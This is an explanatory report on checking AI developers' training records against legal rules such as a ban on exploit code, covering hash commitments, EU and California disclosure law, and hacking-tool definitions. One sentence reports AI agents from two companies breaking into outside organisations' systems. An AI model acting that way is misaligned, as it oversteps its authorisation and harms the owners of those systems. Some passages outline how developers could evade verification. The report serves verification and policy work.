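# Checking AI training records against legal rules on data and code

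## What a training run records and who checks it

Training verification means that someone outside an AI company checks what data and code went into an AI model and whether they met the rules that applied. A rule might, for example, bar exploit code, which uses a security flaw to gain access or control that the system's owner did not allow. A finished model is a large file of numbers that doesn't list the data and code used to make it. An outsider therefore has to rely mostly on the developer's own records, and a developer that broke a rule has a strong reason to alter them.

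The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, found that the public and policymakers know little about how companies build most of the leading models. A few developers publish nearly everything, but others withhold details, sometimes for the legitimate reason that competitors would copy them.

### How training turns text into weights

A language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a huge number of adjustable values called weights. Training sets the weights. Software first splits the training text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model learns by predicting each token from the ones before it.

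One training step goes as follows. The computer takes a batch, a small slice of the training data, and the model assigns a probability to every possible next token at each position in it. A formula, the loss, turns the quality of those predictions into a single number. For language models the loss is normally the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. A probability of 0.25 costs 1.39, and a probability of 0.5 costs only 0.69. The computer then calculates the gradient, which gives, for each weight, how steeply the loss would rise if that weight went up a little. Finally it moves every weight a short way in the opposite direction:

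$$W_{t+1} = W_t - \eta\, g_t$$

Here $W_t$ stands for the weights before step $t$, $g_t$ for the gradient, and $\eta$ for the learning rate, which controls how far the weights move. With a learning rate of 0.0003, a weight of 0.8 whose gradient is 2 becomes 0.7994. Most real runs use a more elaborate update rule, called an optimizer, that also keeps running averages of earlier gradients. The process then repeats with the next batch.

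*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, which published the data, code, checkpoints and logs for every stage. The smaller base model has about 7 billion weights. Each pre-training batch held 512 sequences of 8,192 tokens, or about 4.2 million tokens. Pre-training covered 5.93 trillion tokens in total, which took roughly 1.4 million steps.

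Batch size and learning rate are hyperparameters, settings that people choose and training does not adjust. A random seed is a short number that starts a random-number generator, and the same seed always gives the same "random" sequence. The seed typically determines the starting weights and how the data is shuffled, so a run with a different seed ends with different weights, even on identical text.

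During the run, the developer saves checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at one moment. Continuing from a checkpoint exactly as the original run did also requires the optimizer's running averages. *SwaFlow* (2026), an open release of experimental language models, includes 386 full training states of this kind, along with the order of the data and code that can regenerate the text behind any step. Anyone with enough chips can load one of those states, supply the batches that came next, and see how the weights change.

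Developers train models in stages. Pre-training comes first and uses by far the most data, much of it from the web. Fine-tuning continues on smaller, chosen sets, such as questions paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts at a task, a person or a program scores them, and the updates make high-scoring attempts more likely. A rule on exploit code has to cover all of these stages, because a pre-training corpus with no exploit code doesn't show what the developer used afterwards. During reinforcement learning, a model learning to break into practice machines would write exploit code itself, so the forbidden code would not exist until the run was under way.

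### Hashes and commitments

A training corpus can run to many terabytes, and developers rarely want to hand it over. They can still commit publicly to its exact content by publishing a digest, a short string that a hash function computes from a file of almost any length. *Secure Hash Standard (SHS)* (2012), from the US standards institute NIST, specifies several such functions, including SHA-256, which produces 256-bit digests. The SHA-256 digest of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and that of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Any change to a file will almost certainly change its digest, and finding two different files with the same digest is computationally infeasible.

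That makes a digest useful as a commitment. The developer publishes it early and reveals the file later, and anyone can recompute the digest to confirm that the file is the same. But a digest alone doesn't hide short or guessable content. Suppose a regulator wants a sealed answer, before training starts, to whether the corpus contains exploit code. If the developer publishes the digest of "no", an outsider can hash both "yes" and "no" and see which one matches. The developer therefore adds a long random string to the answer before hashing, and later discloses the answer and the string together.

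The same procedure works for a whole corpus. If the developer commits to it on the first day and later deletes a single file, the digests will no longer match. But a commitment cannot show that the account was true to begin with, because a developer can commit to one corpus and train on another.

Current designs commit throughout the run instead of once at the start. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) adds an entry to a chain at every weight update, with compact fingerprints of the data, the weights and the optimizer's state. Each entry depends on the one before, so nobody can rewrite an early step without detection. Liu and Sharma tested the method on models of 100 million to 2 billion weights. On a model at the top of that range, training took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times the memory. These models are small by current standards, and the added time and memory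 could differ at the scale of a leading developer.

### The training record

The standard definition of what a developer should keep comes from Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, a proposal for enforcing rules on large training runs by monitoring the chips that carry them out. Shavit's "training transcript", here the training record, has three parts:

$$T = \{M, D, W\}$$

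$M$ is the information someone would need to reproduce the run, including the hyperparameters, the random seed and the loss function. $D$ is the training data, batch by batch, in the order of use. $W$ is the series of checkpoints saved during the run.

The definition includes the order of the documents because the same documents in a different order lead to different weights. It includes the checkpoints so that the record can be tested in pieces. A checker who starts from one checkpoint and applies the settings in $M$ to the batches in $D$ that came next should get weights very close to the following checkpoint. They will not match exactly, because small variations in the hardware make even honest repetitions give slightly different weights. Most of the authenticity tests researchers have built start from this relation between neighbouring checkpoints.

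Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, use the same three parts and suggest that $M$ might also cover details of the software and hardware. They point out that developers already save checkpoints routinely during large runs. Their method adds modest requirements to this practice, as the developer also has to fix the data order and the starting seed, and keep the seeds. Storage is a heavier burden, because the developer has to keep the checkpoints until somebody inspects them, and Shavit notes that a single checkpoint may take up terabytes.

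Some proposals call for much smaller records. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) describes a signed statement, distributed with a model, that lists dataset versions and digests, the training code, the software environment, hashed hyperparameters and seeds, the type of chip, and the start and end times. Because the statement applies to one exact model file, it helps a company know what it has downloaded. But digests don't contain the text of the data, so searching for exploit code would require access to the data as well.

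Real runs are also less orderly than $\{M, D, W\}$ suggests. Pre-training the larger Olmo 3 model took about nine and a half days on 512 chips and another 35 days on 1,024, including crashes and restarts. In the next stage, the team trained it twice on differently ordered data and averaged the resulting weights. No single sequence of training steps produces the averaged model, so the record has to show both branches and the averaging. The team also ran each post-training stage several times with different learning rates. The discarded attempts also used chips and data, so a verifier who finds traces of them needs a way to tell an abandoned experiment from a hidden run.

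### Developer and verifier

The developer trains the model and has to use this record to show that it complied with the rules. Technical papers call the developer the Prover, a term from cryptography. A verifier checks this, and might be a regulator, an auditor, a court expert or another state.

Shavit assumes that the developer is a "covert adversary", which may gain from breaking a rule but will try only if it can still appear compliant. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud make the same assumption. Under it, a check can be imperfect if the chance of exposure is high enough to deter the developer, and a refusal to cooperate counts as a sign of guilt, much as it would in a financial audit. The assumption fits a company that could lose its reputation and licence, but it fits less well for a government that expects to gain a decisive lead before inspectors reach their verdict. It does not cover open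 defiance.

A national regulator can order companies to keep records, as many governments already do for financial transactions, and can seek civil or criminal penalties against those that lie. States that check each other have no such powers, so their task is harder. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers mostly at RAND, takes two models from nuclear arms control. The United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other directly, while the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects as a third party. When states check each other, the Prover may itself be a government that controls the companies on its territory and employs skilled hackers.

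Choi and colleagues assume that the verifier is allowed to see the data and weights and will keep them secret. A company might reluctantly accept that from its own regulator, but a state is unlikely to accept it from a rival. Shavit's scheme and the one by Baker and colleagues are therefore designed around checks that don't give the verifier the raw files.

### Three ways to break one rule

Shavit lists several properties that a verifier could determine from a training record, including the total amount of computing used, the share of steps that used reinforcement learning, and "whether a language model's text dataset contains code for cybersecurity exploits". The last property is specific enough to show where a check can fail, though it is still some way from a finished legal rule.

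In Baker and colleagues' scheme, the developer first confidentially declares the large computing clusters it owns and what it did with them, including the models, data and code. The verifier then checks three things, any of which can fail independently: whether the declared run happened as declared, whether it meets the rule, and whether the developer left anything out. Baker and colleagues divide omissions into undeclared use of known clusters and use of clusters the verifier doesn't know about. If the declarations are accurate, compliant and complete, no large-scale violation took place.

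A developer could train on a corpus containing ten thousand exploit files, then remove them from the copy it declares. A search of that copy would find none of them, and the computing time would be accounted for. The only false claim would be that the declared corpus produced the checkpoints. A commitment to the corpus made before training would expose the deletion, unless the developer had committed to the cleaned copy.

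A developer could instead declare all its data truthfully, including files of exploit code, and hope that nobody notices them. Baker and colleagues describe a parallel case, in which a developer honestly declares data that contains prohibited biological sequences. Such files could go unnoticed because training datasets are so large. The web text for Olmo 3 still contained 9.7 billion documents after duplicates were removed. Repeating the training would only confirm that the record is genuine, so the verifier has to examine the data itself, using an agreed definition of exploit code. The developer may not know the exploit code is there, since a developer that collects web text in bulk can pick it up by accident.

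The declared run may also follow the rules and be recorded accurately, but the developer could afterwards fine-tune a copy of the model on exploit files. It could do this on the same chips, during hours it reports as maintenance, or in a secret data centre. Even a careful study of the declared record would not reveal this second run. The evidence would have to come from elsewhere, such as an inspection of the chips.

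A developer that wants to cheat will pick the route least likely to get it caught. Baker and colleagues conclude that a verification system is about as strong as its weakest part. If a verifier would catch a forged record 95 per cent of the time and forbidden files 90 per cent of the time, but a hidden run only 20 per cent of the time, its chance of catching a well-informed cheat is about 20 per cent. This approximation ignores the possibility that hiding a run may cost more than forging a record, and that a developer might spread small violations over several routes.

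Baker and colleagues' framework also has a lower limit. It covers activity on the scale of thousands of high-end chips over several months, and a secret fine-tuning run could be far smaller. They apply the same limit to data. A rule on 90 per cent of a leading model's training data falls within their scope, but a rule on all of it may not, because a small amount of computing is enough to break it. A total ban on exploit code applies to all of the data, so it may fall outside their scope. A forbidden file of 2,000 tokens would fill about one two-thousandth of one batch in Olmo 3's run of 1.4 million batches.

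## Legal rules on training data and code, and the records they require

Rules on training differ in what they restrict, and so in which records the developer has to keep. The record needed to check a ban on exploit code, for example, may be useless for checking another kind of rule. Baker and colleagues argue that a verifier could check any rule on large-scale AI that lawmakers can state as a measurable property of models, data or code. By "code" they mainly mean the training algorithm and its settings.

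### Five kinds of rules

| What the rule restricts | Example | Status | What the record must hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where data came from | Respecting a website owner's refusal to allow copying | Law in the EU | The source of each file, the date of copying and the permissions that applied that day |
| What data contains | No exploit code | Proposal | The full text, including text the model wrote during training |
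| How much of one kind | At most 5 per cent coding tokens | Proposal | The category and length of each file, and how often training used it |
| How the model is trained | A limit on reinforcement learning | Hypothetical | Training code, settings and logs for every stage |
| What the model can do | Assessing the most advanced models for serious risks | Law in the EU | The exact model file, the tests and their results |

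Most existing law on training data concerns where the data came from. To show whether a developer followed such a law, records must include dates as well as web addresses, because a site's owner may allow copying in March and forbid it in June.

Checking a rule on the content of training data requires the text itself. A list of sources helps little, since a code-hosting site stores exploit files alongside millions of harmless ones. Of the hypothetical rules Baker and colleagues list, a limit on weapons data in models built for military use is the closest to a ban on exploit code. They warn that small AI models, which their methods don't necessarily cover, may often be enough for narrow military tasks.

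To check a rule on amounts, such as the 5 per cent cap or the thresholds that a Chinese standard applies to samples of training text, the verifier also has to know how often the developer repeated data during training. A developer that goes through its code files three times trains on three times as much code as it has stored.

A verifier could check a rule on a model's abilities without seeing any training data, using only the model file and an agreed test. A digest of the file could then confirm that the developer released the model that was tested. But a model's behaviour is poor evidence of how it was trained. Baker and colleagues give the example of a model that is open to malicious use, either because its safeguards never worked or because somebody removed them by fine-tuning.

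Neither of the two main laws on training records, the EU's AI Act and California's AB 2013, forbids exploit code in the training data of a general-purpose model. The ban and the 5 per cent cap are both proposals. The two laws mostly make developers describe their data, through different duties. A duty to disclose produces a public statement, a duty to keep records produces a document that an official may later ask for, and a duty to submit to inspection lets the official examine what the document describes. For verification, the important question about each duty is whether an outsider with the required document could detect a false statement in it.

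### Technical documentation and copyright policy in the EU

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its duties on general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, have applied since 2 August 2025. The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 amendment, postponed the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028 but did not delay the start of enforcement for general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Article 53* page reproduces the main duties and marks the 2026 changes.

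First, the developer has to write technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model, keep it up to date, and give it on request to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. An annex to the Act lists the minimum contents. Prighter's *Annex XI*, a copy of that list, begins with the model's intended tasks, release date, architecture and number of weights. It also covers the type and origin of the training data, how the developer selected and cleaned it, the number of data points, and the computing used.

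Someone who holds this document can at least test whether its numbers fit together. For an ordinary language model, the number of arithmetic operations in training, $C$, is roughly

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of weights and $D$ the number of tokens. The smaller Olmo 3 model, with about 7 billion weights and 5.93 trillion tokens of pre-training, comes to about $2.5 \times 10^{23}$ operations. If its documentation gave that amount of computing but only half the tokens, an expert would notice. However, the developer supplies all three numbers and can adjust them together. The test is also far too coarse for small amounts of forbidden data. A billion tokens of exploit code would increase Olmo 3's total by 0.017 per cent, well within the error of the formula.

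Article 53 also requires developers to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. Under a 2019 directive, anyone with lawful access to a work may copy it for text and data mining (automated analysis) unless the rightsholder has reserved that use. The policy must explain how the developer identifies and respects these reservations.

A developer's policy describes what it intends to do, but its crawler, the program that collects web pages, may not follow the policy. A website's owner is better placed than most outsiders to notice. If the owner forbids copying on 1 March and the server's log shows a visit from the developer's crawler on 10 March, something has gone wrong. But the log shows only that the crawler copied the page, which the developer may have discarded before training. And if the developer got the page from another organisation's collection, its own crawler will not appear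 in the log.

Law Society of Ireland's *AI models must now set out training-data provenance* notes that rightsholders carry the burden of proving that a developer used their work. They have to do so without the technical documentation, which goes to officials and not to them. In a recent case, the publisher Like Company sued Google Ireland in a Hungarian court over the Gemini chatbot's use of its news articles, and the court referred several questions to the EU's Court of Justice. Szpunar (2026), in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, advised the Court that the questions about training were hypothetical, because nothing supported the assumption that Google had trained its models on the publisher's articles. He still analysed training under the text-and-data-mining exception. His opinion does not bind the Court.

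The law may change. In November 2026, Euronews' *Germany and 10 other EU countries urge new copyright rules* (2026) reported a joint call for new rules on AI, though the call is so far only a political demand.

### The public summary of training content

The part of Article 53 that outsiders can actually read is a public summary of the training content. Developers have to use a form that the Commission wrote, the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). The form covers every stage from pre-training to fine-tuning, and the duty extends to open-source models. Models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027. Among other things, the developer has to give:

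- the size of the text data, by choosing one of three ranges: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or over 10 trillion
- the names of large public datasets, where "large" means more than 3 per cent of all the public data of that type used in training
- the names of its crawlers, the period of collection, and the top 10 per cent of the internet domains it collected from, ranked by amount of content (for smaller companies, the top 5 per cent or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower)
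- whether it has commercial licences from rightsholders, and for what type of media
- whether it trained on users' data or on text generated by other AI models, and which models those were
- a general description of how it removed illegal content.

These fields are much too broad to reveal exploit code, even when a developer fills them in truthfully. Olmo 3's pre-training text would fall into the middle range, and so would a corpus one thousandth of the size. Suppose a developer uses 6 trillion tokens of public text datasets. A dataset then counts as large only if it exceeds 180 billion tokens, so the developer would not have to name a 50-billion-token collection of hacking tools and could cover it with a general description of its smaller datasets. If the developer had collected the same files itself from a big code-hosting site, the form would show one domain name and perhaps the words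 "source code".

The Commission deliberately left out finer detail because it had to protect trade secrets and because the Act's preamble calls for a summary that is "generally comprehensive" and not "technically detailed". The form therefore doesn't require the exact mix of sources. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* criticises this choice and argues that the broad ranges are too ambiguous to hold developers to account. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) describes a general "specification gap" between the goals of a transparency law and the disclosures that would achieve them. The EU summary is an example. It is meant partly to help rightsholders exercise their rights, but they can't use it to find out whether a particular book or article is in the corpus. The Commission recommends that developers answer questions about domains missing from the list, but this is voluntary,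 and rightsholders would again have to take the developer's word for the answer.

Outsiders can still catch some false statements if they know something that is not on the form. A publisher that sold its archive to a developer knows that a "no" under commercial licences is false. If the developer names a public dataset and its version, anyone can download it and search it for exploit code, which makes this the most useful entry for a verifier. A missing source is much harder to detect. A website owner whose domain is absent from the list can't tell whether the developer left it out dishonestly or it fell below the top 10 per cent.

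Many summaries contain less than the form requires. ADAPT Centre's *New Findings from a Mozilla-funded project at the AI Accountability Lab* (2026) reported in March that only four developers had published a summary, all for small or open-source models. By August, a search had found 39 summaries, and a preliminary estimate was that 20 models still lacked one, according to AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). The researchers graded 38 of the summaries using their method from *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026). Typical grades were C for transparency and C- to D for usefulness.

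No developer had named the websites it crawled, although the form explicitly requires domains. Most said they used Common Crawl, a public collection of web pages that is updated regularly, but did not give the version, so outsiders could not look up which pages it contained. Some described their filters with wording such as "may use", which is almost impossible to disprove. OpenAI had published a summary for GPT 5.6 Luna but not for GPT 5.6 Sol, and the lab could not tell whether that summary was meant to cover both models. The lab found only one summary from a Chinese developer, MiniMax.

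### The Commission's powers and their first use

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can request information and documents, obtain access to a model for evaluation, and require corrective measures, according to the law firm WSGR's briefing *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The maximum fine is 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, 3 per cent would be more than €9 billion, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* A Commission spokesman said in September that it could also restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026).

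Articles 91 and 92 let the Commission inspect more than the public summary. Under Article 91, it can demand the technical documentation and any further information it needs to judge compliance. Under Article 92, it can request access to the model, including source code. Neither article mentions training datasets by name. According to the Commission's notice on the summaries, the AI Office may check whether a developer has filled in the form correctly, but it will not go through the data work by work or check whether the developer trained on specific content. A regulator enforcing a ban on exploit code would have to check for specific content, so it would need a different mandate.

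It would also need staff. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the unit responsible for evaluating models had 36 people in July.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after the powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. More than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with copyright law. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the Commission had contacted developers that had not published a training summary or had ignored earlier informal questions. If a company doesn't answer, the Commission can send a further request, after which the company risks a fine for not replying.

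Some leading developers also received questions about security. The requests to OpenAI and Anthropic came after their AI agents broke into outside organisations' systems. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews report, adds that the AI Office had found the documents the two companies volunteered insufficient. These accounts describe officials asking for explanations and documents, but not searching a training corpus.

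The AI Office has also opened a complaint tool and a separate tool for whistleblowers. The whistleblower tool may be more useful for exposing false statements about data, because an engineer who helped assemble a corpus can contradict a summary that an outsider would have no reason to doubt.

### California's AB 2013

Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 2013 has required developers of generative AI systems to post a high-level summary of their training datasets on their websites. The law applies to systems released on or after 1 January 2022 and available to Californians, including free ones. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) lists the twelve topics the summary must cover, including the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of data points, the dates of collection, any purchases or licences, and whether the data contains personal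 information or material protected by intellectual property rights. The developer must also state whether it used synthetic data. The law exempts systems used only for security and integrity or for operating aircraft, as well as some federal defence systems.

California's AB 2013 doesn't give the state power to inspect the data, and it has no penalty of its own. According to an analysis for the state legislature, it would likely be enforced through the state's Unfair Competition Law. The published summaries are very general. OpenAI's summary groups the data for all its systems into broad sources, such as public material, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data, and gives around 2018 as the start of collection. A reader could disprove little of this. A statement that a company used no licensed data would be easier to disprove, because any company that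 had sold it a licence would know the statement was false.

xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, sued California in December 2025 to block the law, which it called a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", as Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reported. It argues that the state is forcing it to speak in violation of the First Amendment, that the law is too vague, and that forced disclosure of trade secrets amounts to taking property without compensation. Even a partial list of its sources, in its view, could show rivals what data to collect. California replies that the summaries are factual information about a product, and that xAI has not identified a specific trade secret it would have to publish.

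The district judge, Jesus Bernal, refused on 4 March 2026 to suspend the law while the case continues. He treated the summaries as probably commercial speech, which the US Constitution protects less strongly, and found that xAI had not shown it was likely to win. Jones Walker's *When Courts Become the Regulator* stresses that this decision on emergency relief did not settle whether the law is constitutional. xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, which heard the case on 18 November. One of the judges asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand such information ends. The court had not published a decision by 28 November, and the law remained in effect.

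California's lawyers argue that AB 2013 requires only high-level descriptions, which helps them against xAI's trade-secret claim but makes verification difficult, because such descriptions are the hardest to prove false. A law that made developers list every dataset and its digest would be far more useful to a verifier, but xAI would have stronger objections to it.

### Personal data

Data protection law limits training differently, because it applies to information about identifiable people whatever the data is for. In the EU, the main law is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Large collections of web text inevitably contain personal data, and so does source code, because programmers often leave their names and email addresses in it.

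Under the GDPR, a developer needs a legal basis for using personal data, such as consent or a legitimate interest that the rights of the people concerned do not override. The developer may not use more personal data than its purpose requires, and stricter conditions apply to sensitive information, such as health data. The AI Act does not relax these requirements. Under the Commission's notice, the developer remains responsible for collecting data lawfully, and the public summary does not replace the information that a company must give to individuals.

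The GDPR also makes the company responsible for demonstrating that it complies. The company normally has to record its purposes for using personal data and the categories of people and data involved. An outsider with that record could rarely detect a false statement in it, because it lists categories rather than files. Individuals can ask a company whether it holds data about them, and they may recognise a false denial if they have seen their data in its possession. But someone who only published a web page cannot easily prove that it ended up in a training corpus.

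National data protection authorities can go much further. They can demand access to the personal data itself and to a company's premises and equipment, order the company to erase data, and fine it up to 4 per cent of its worldwide turnover. These powers are the closest in current law to the inspection that a content rule would need, but authorities can use them only to protect personal data. An exploit file that contains no information about anyone is outside their remit.

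### Signed records

Under all of these laws, the developer writes the document and outsiders have to find any evidence against it. In *AIBoMGen*, Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues (2026) make the same complaint about model cards, the descriptions that developers commonly publish with a model. Developers write these cards by hand, so nobody can guarantee they are complete or accurate. The researchers instead built a platform that runs the training itself and writes the record as it goes.

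A developer using AIBoMGen uploads a dataset, a model and the settings. The platform trains the model, computes SHA-256 digests of the inputs and outputs, and signs the resulting list with its own key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, so the developer can't pass off a cleaned copy of the dataset as the original. In the AIBoMGen team's tests, the platform reliably detected unauthorised changes to the files and added negligible computing time.

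An outsider who also has the files could detect a false statement in this document. Neither Article 53 nor AB 2013 requires anything like it. It also depends on trusting whoever runs the platform, and the team suggests that a government consumer protection agency could back it. The prototype falls far short of what a leading developer would need. It handles only simple classification and regression tasks on tables and images, and it keeps its record trustworthy by not running the developer's own code.

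## Defining a ban on exploit code so that it can be tested

Even a record as reliable as AIBoMGen's only lists the files a developer used, so someone still has to decide which of them the law forbids. Suppose a law reads, in full, "no model may be trained on code for breaching data security". Two honest inspectors could search the same corpus and reach opposite results because they disagree about whether to count a program that recovers forgotten passwords. They might also disagree about whether one exploit file in a billion is enough to break the law, or whether the ban covers exploit code that the model wrote itself during reinforcement learning.

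A checkable rule prevents most of these disagreements by naming a property that can be confirmed or ruled out with an agreed test on the data, code or model. Shavit's proposed property, whether a text dataset contains exploit code, still needs a definition of "exploit" and a limit on how much is allowed. The definition is harder to set than the limit. Lawmakers have been trying to define hacking tools since 2001, with mixed results.

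### Hacking tools in earlier law

The Budapest Convention, a cybercrime treaty that opened for signature in 2001, obliges its members to outlaw certain hacking tools. Article 6 applies to making, selling or distributing a program "designed or adapted primarily for the purpose of committing" offences such as breaking into a computer or intercepting data. According to the official commentary by the Council of Europe, which drew up the treaty, the drafters considered covering only tools designed exclusively or specifically for crime, but prosecutors would rarely have been able to prove this. They also rejected covering every tool, even those sold legally, because guilt would then have depended entirely on what the person intended. They chose "primarily" and expected it to exclude most dual-use code, which serves both attack and defence, such as a tool for testing one's own network.

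Even when a tool meets this definition, a person commits the offence only if they intend it to be used in one of these crimes. The article expressly exempts authorised testing and the protection of computer systems. It also lets states set a minimum number of tools below which possession is not punished, since the number helps to prove criminal intent.

Germany implemented Article 6 in August 2007 as section 202c of its criminal code. The section punishes anyone who makes, obtains or distributes a program whose purpose is to illegally access or intercept data, in preparation for such a crime. The German text left out the word "primarily", and many IT security workers no longer knew which tools they could use. *Hacker-Paragraph* (2007), a note by the law firm Feil Rechtsanwälte, reports that by mid-September the magazine TecChannel had filed a criminal complaint against the government's IT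 security office, which had promoted the password-cracking program John the Ripper.

Three people challenged the section in the Federal Constitutional Court: the head of a firm that tests clients' networks by attacking them, a Berlin professor who taught students to use security tools, and a Linux user. The court declined to hear their complaints because the section did not apply to what they were doing (BVerfG, 2009). It read section 202c as covering a program only if its author wrote or altered it intending to commit these crimes. That intention must also be visible in the program itself or in sales and advertising clearly aimed at illegal use. Being suitable for crime, or even especially suitable, is not enough. The section therefore did not cover nmap, a tool that gathers information about computers on a network, although attackers often use it to prepare a break-in.

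The network tester's case was harder, because his firm also downloaded malware from anonymous hacker forums. BVerfG accepted that this malware was probably written for crime. The tester still committed no offence, since he used it only with the consent of the systems' owners. If he had posted the same files openly on the internet, he could have been liable for accepting that strangers would misuse them.

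A training ban copied from section 202c would rarely apply to an AI company. Like the tester, the company normally has no plan to break into anything, even if its corpus contains a lot of malware. A prosecutor would have to show that the company expected its model to help intruders and accepted this.

Export law instead defined the software mainly by what it does. In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about 40 states that coordinate their export controls, added "intrusion software" to its control list. Privacy International's *US Publishes Proposed Rules Implementing 2013 Wassenaar Agreements* describes the targets as surveillance tools, commonly called spyware or state trojans. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, calls the entry the closest precedent for multilateral export controls on a category of software.

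The definition appears in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015), the draft US rule for adopting the entry. Intrusion software must be specially designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools, such as antivirus programs, or to defeat a computer's protective measures. It must also either extract or change data, or divert a program from its normal path so that it carries out instructions from outside. Debuggers, copy-protection software and programs for tracking lost devices are exempt.

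The controls applied to the systems that generate, deliver or operate intrusion software, and to the technology for developing it, but not to the software itself. The Bureau of Industry and Security acknowledged that this included some penetration-testing products, which look for weaknesses by attacking a network with its owner's permission, and unpublished research on security flaws. Exporters would have needed a licence for every country except Canada. Officials would normally have refused a licence for products that supported zero-day exploits, which use flaws that the software's maker has not yet fixed.

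The draft drew almost 300 comments, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Information Security Controls* (2021). In many of them, commenters said the entries covered far more than intended and the control on technology could cripple legitimate research. The United States dropped the draft and renegotiated the entries with the other Wassenaar states. In December 2017 the member states narrowed the entries on equipment and software to "command and control" tools. They also exempted technology that people exchange to report a flaw or respond to an attack, and software that only provides basic updates.

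The US rule of 2021 then made purpose relevant again. It permits most exports without an individual licence, unless the exporter knows or has reason to know that somebody will use the product against a system without its owner's permission. Published software is exempt from the controls. A training ban could not include this exemption, because published code is what web crawlers collect.

### Can a test on files decide the rule?

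The German and American experience supports an argument that no test on files can enforce such a ban. The law depends on purpose, purpose is not a property of a file, and the verifier sees only files. If all three premises are true, the verifier lacks a fact it needs to apply the law, and better search software won't supply it.

The first premise is true of section 202c, but lawmakers can write a law that doesn't depend on a program's purpose. For example, they could publish a list of forbidden files, with a digest for each one. Checking a corpus would then need no legal judgement. The people who compile the list would still have to consider purpose, but they would do so once, in public and before training starts. However, changing one variable name in a file changes its digest, so the test would have to look for similar text as well as identical files. It would still miss any exploit that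 nobody had listed.

Experts disagree about the second premise. In the German case, the Chaos Computer Club, an association of hackers, argued that a program's purpose always comes from the situation in which somebody uses it. The German Informatics Society agreed that purpose has no technical definition. But the Federal Constitutional Court (BVerfG) thought that the form of a program could sometimes reveal its author's intention. It is hard to think of an innocent purpose for a program that switches off the antivirus software, copies saved passwords and sends them to a hidden address. Either an administrator or an intruder could use a program that lists the open connections on a network.

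A panel of experts could sort the obvious cases, and its verdicts could serve as the agreed test if different panels usually reached the same verdicts. Suppose two panels separately review 1,000 files and disagree about 150 of them, nearly all dual-use code. A developer with many such files in its corpus can't know in advance whether it complies. The law would need a rule for disagreements, such as allowing a file unless four out of five panel members object.

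The third premise is the easiest to reject, because verifiers can look beyond the files. The German court, for example, inferred the purpose of the tester's malware partly from the forums it came from. A rule could also regulate sources or procedures directly, by banning copies of named exploit archives or requiring developers to run an approved filter. A verifier could check both requirements fairly easily, but a developer could satisfy them and still train on exploit code that it found elsewhere or that the filter missed.

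Company documents can also provide evidence. Scher proposes that developers keep meeting notes, code changes and logs of computing jobs for inspectors, and that several employees from different divisions regularly sign statements that no forbidden work is under way. Baker and colleagues add interviews and whistleblower programmes, which need little new technology, though their effectiveness depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. An internal message asking for "more working exploits in the next data mix" would be strong evidence, but finding no such message would prove little, because people who know they may be inspected can avoid writing things down.

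These documents show the developer's purpose, but the German court's definition depends on the purpose of the person who wrote the code. A security researcher may publish an exploit so that others can defend themselves, and a developer may then collect it to build a model that carries out attacks. A training ban based on purpose therefore has to specify whose purpose counts.

The argument is sound against a ban copied from criminal law and enforced only by searching files, but it fails if lawmakers make the difficult judgements beforehand and write them into the rule.

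### Drafting a checkable rule

The definition of exploit code used so far is unsuitable for a test because it depends on the system owner's permission, which is not recorded in the file. A tester with permission and a thief without it may run the same program. The draft can instead refer to the product's own access rules, and count a passage as exploit code if it uses a known flaw to do something those rules should have prevented, such as opening an administrator's account without the password. A laboratory could run the code on an isolated computer with the vulnerable product installed and check whether it does this.

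This property is narrower than the legislature's sentence. The draft would not cover John the Ripper, which guesses passwords without needing a flaw in the product, or ransomware that only encrypts files once an intruder has gained access. A legislature that wanted to forbid these programs would have to define them separately.

A developer could also try to defeat the laboratory test by breaking one line of each exploit. The code would no longer run, but a model could learn almost as much from it. The draft therefore allows the laboratory to repair up to ten lines. Code that gains access during the test is an exploit, but code that fails may still be one, because the laboratory may not have found the right conditions. The mathematician Henry Rice proved in 1953 that no general procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether it has a particular non-trivial behaviour.

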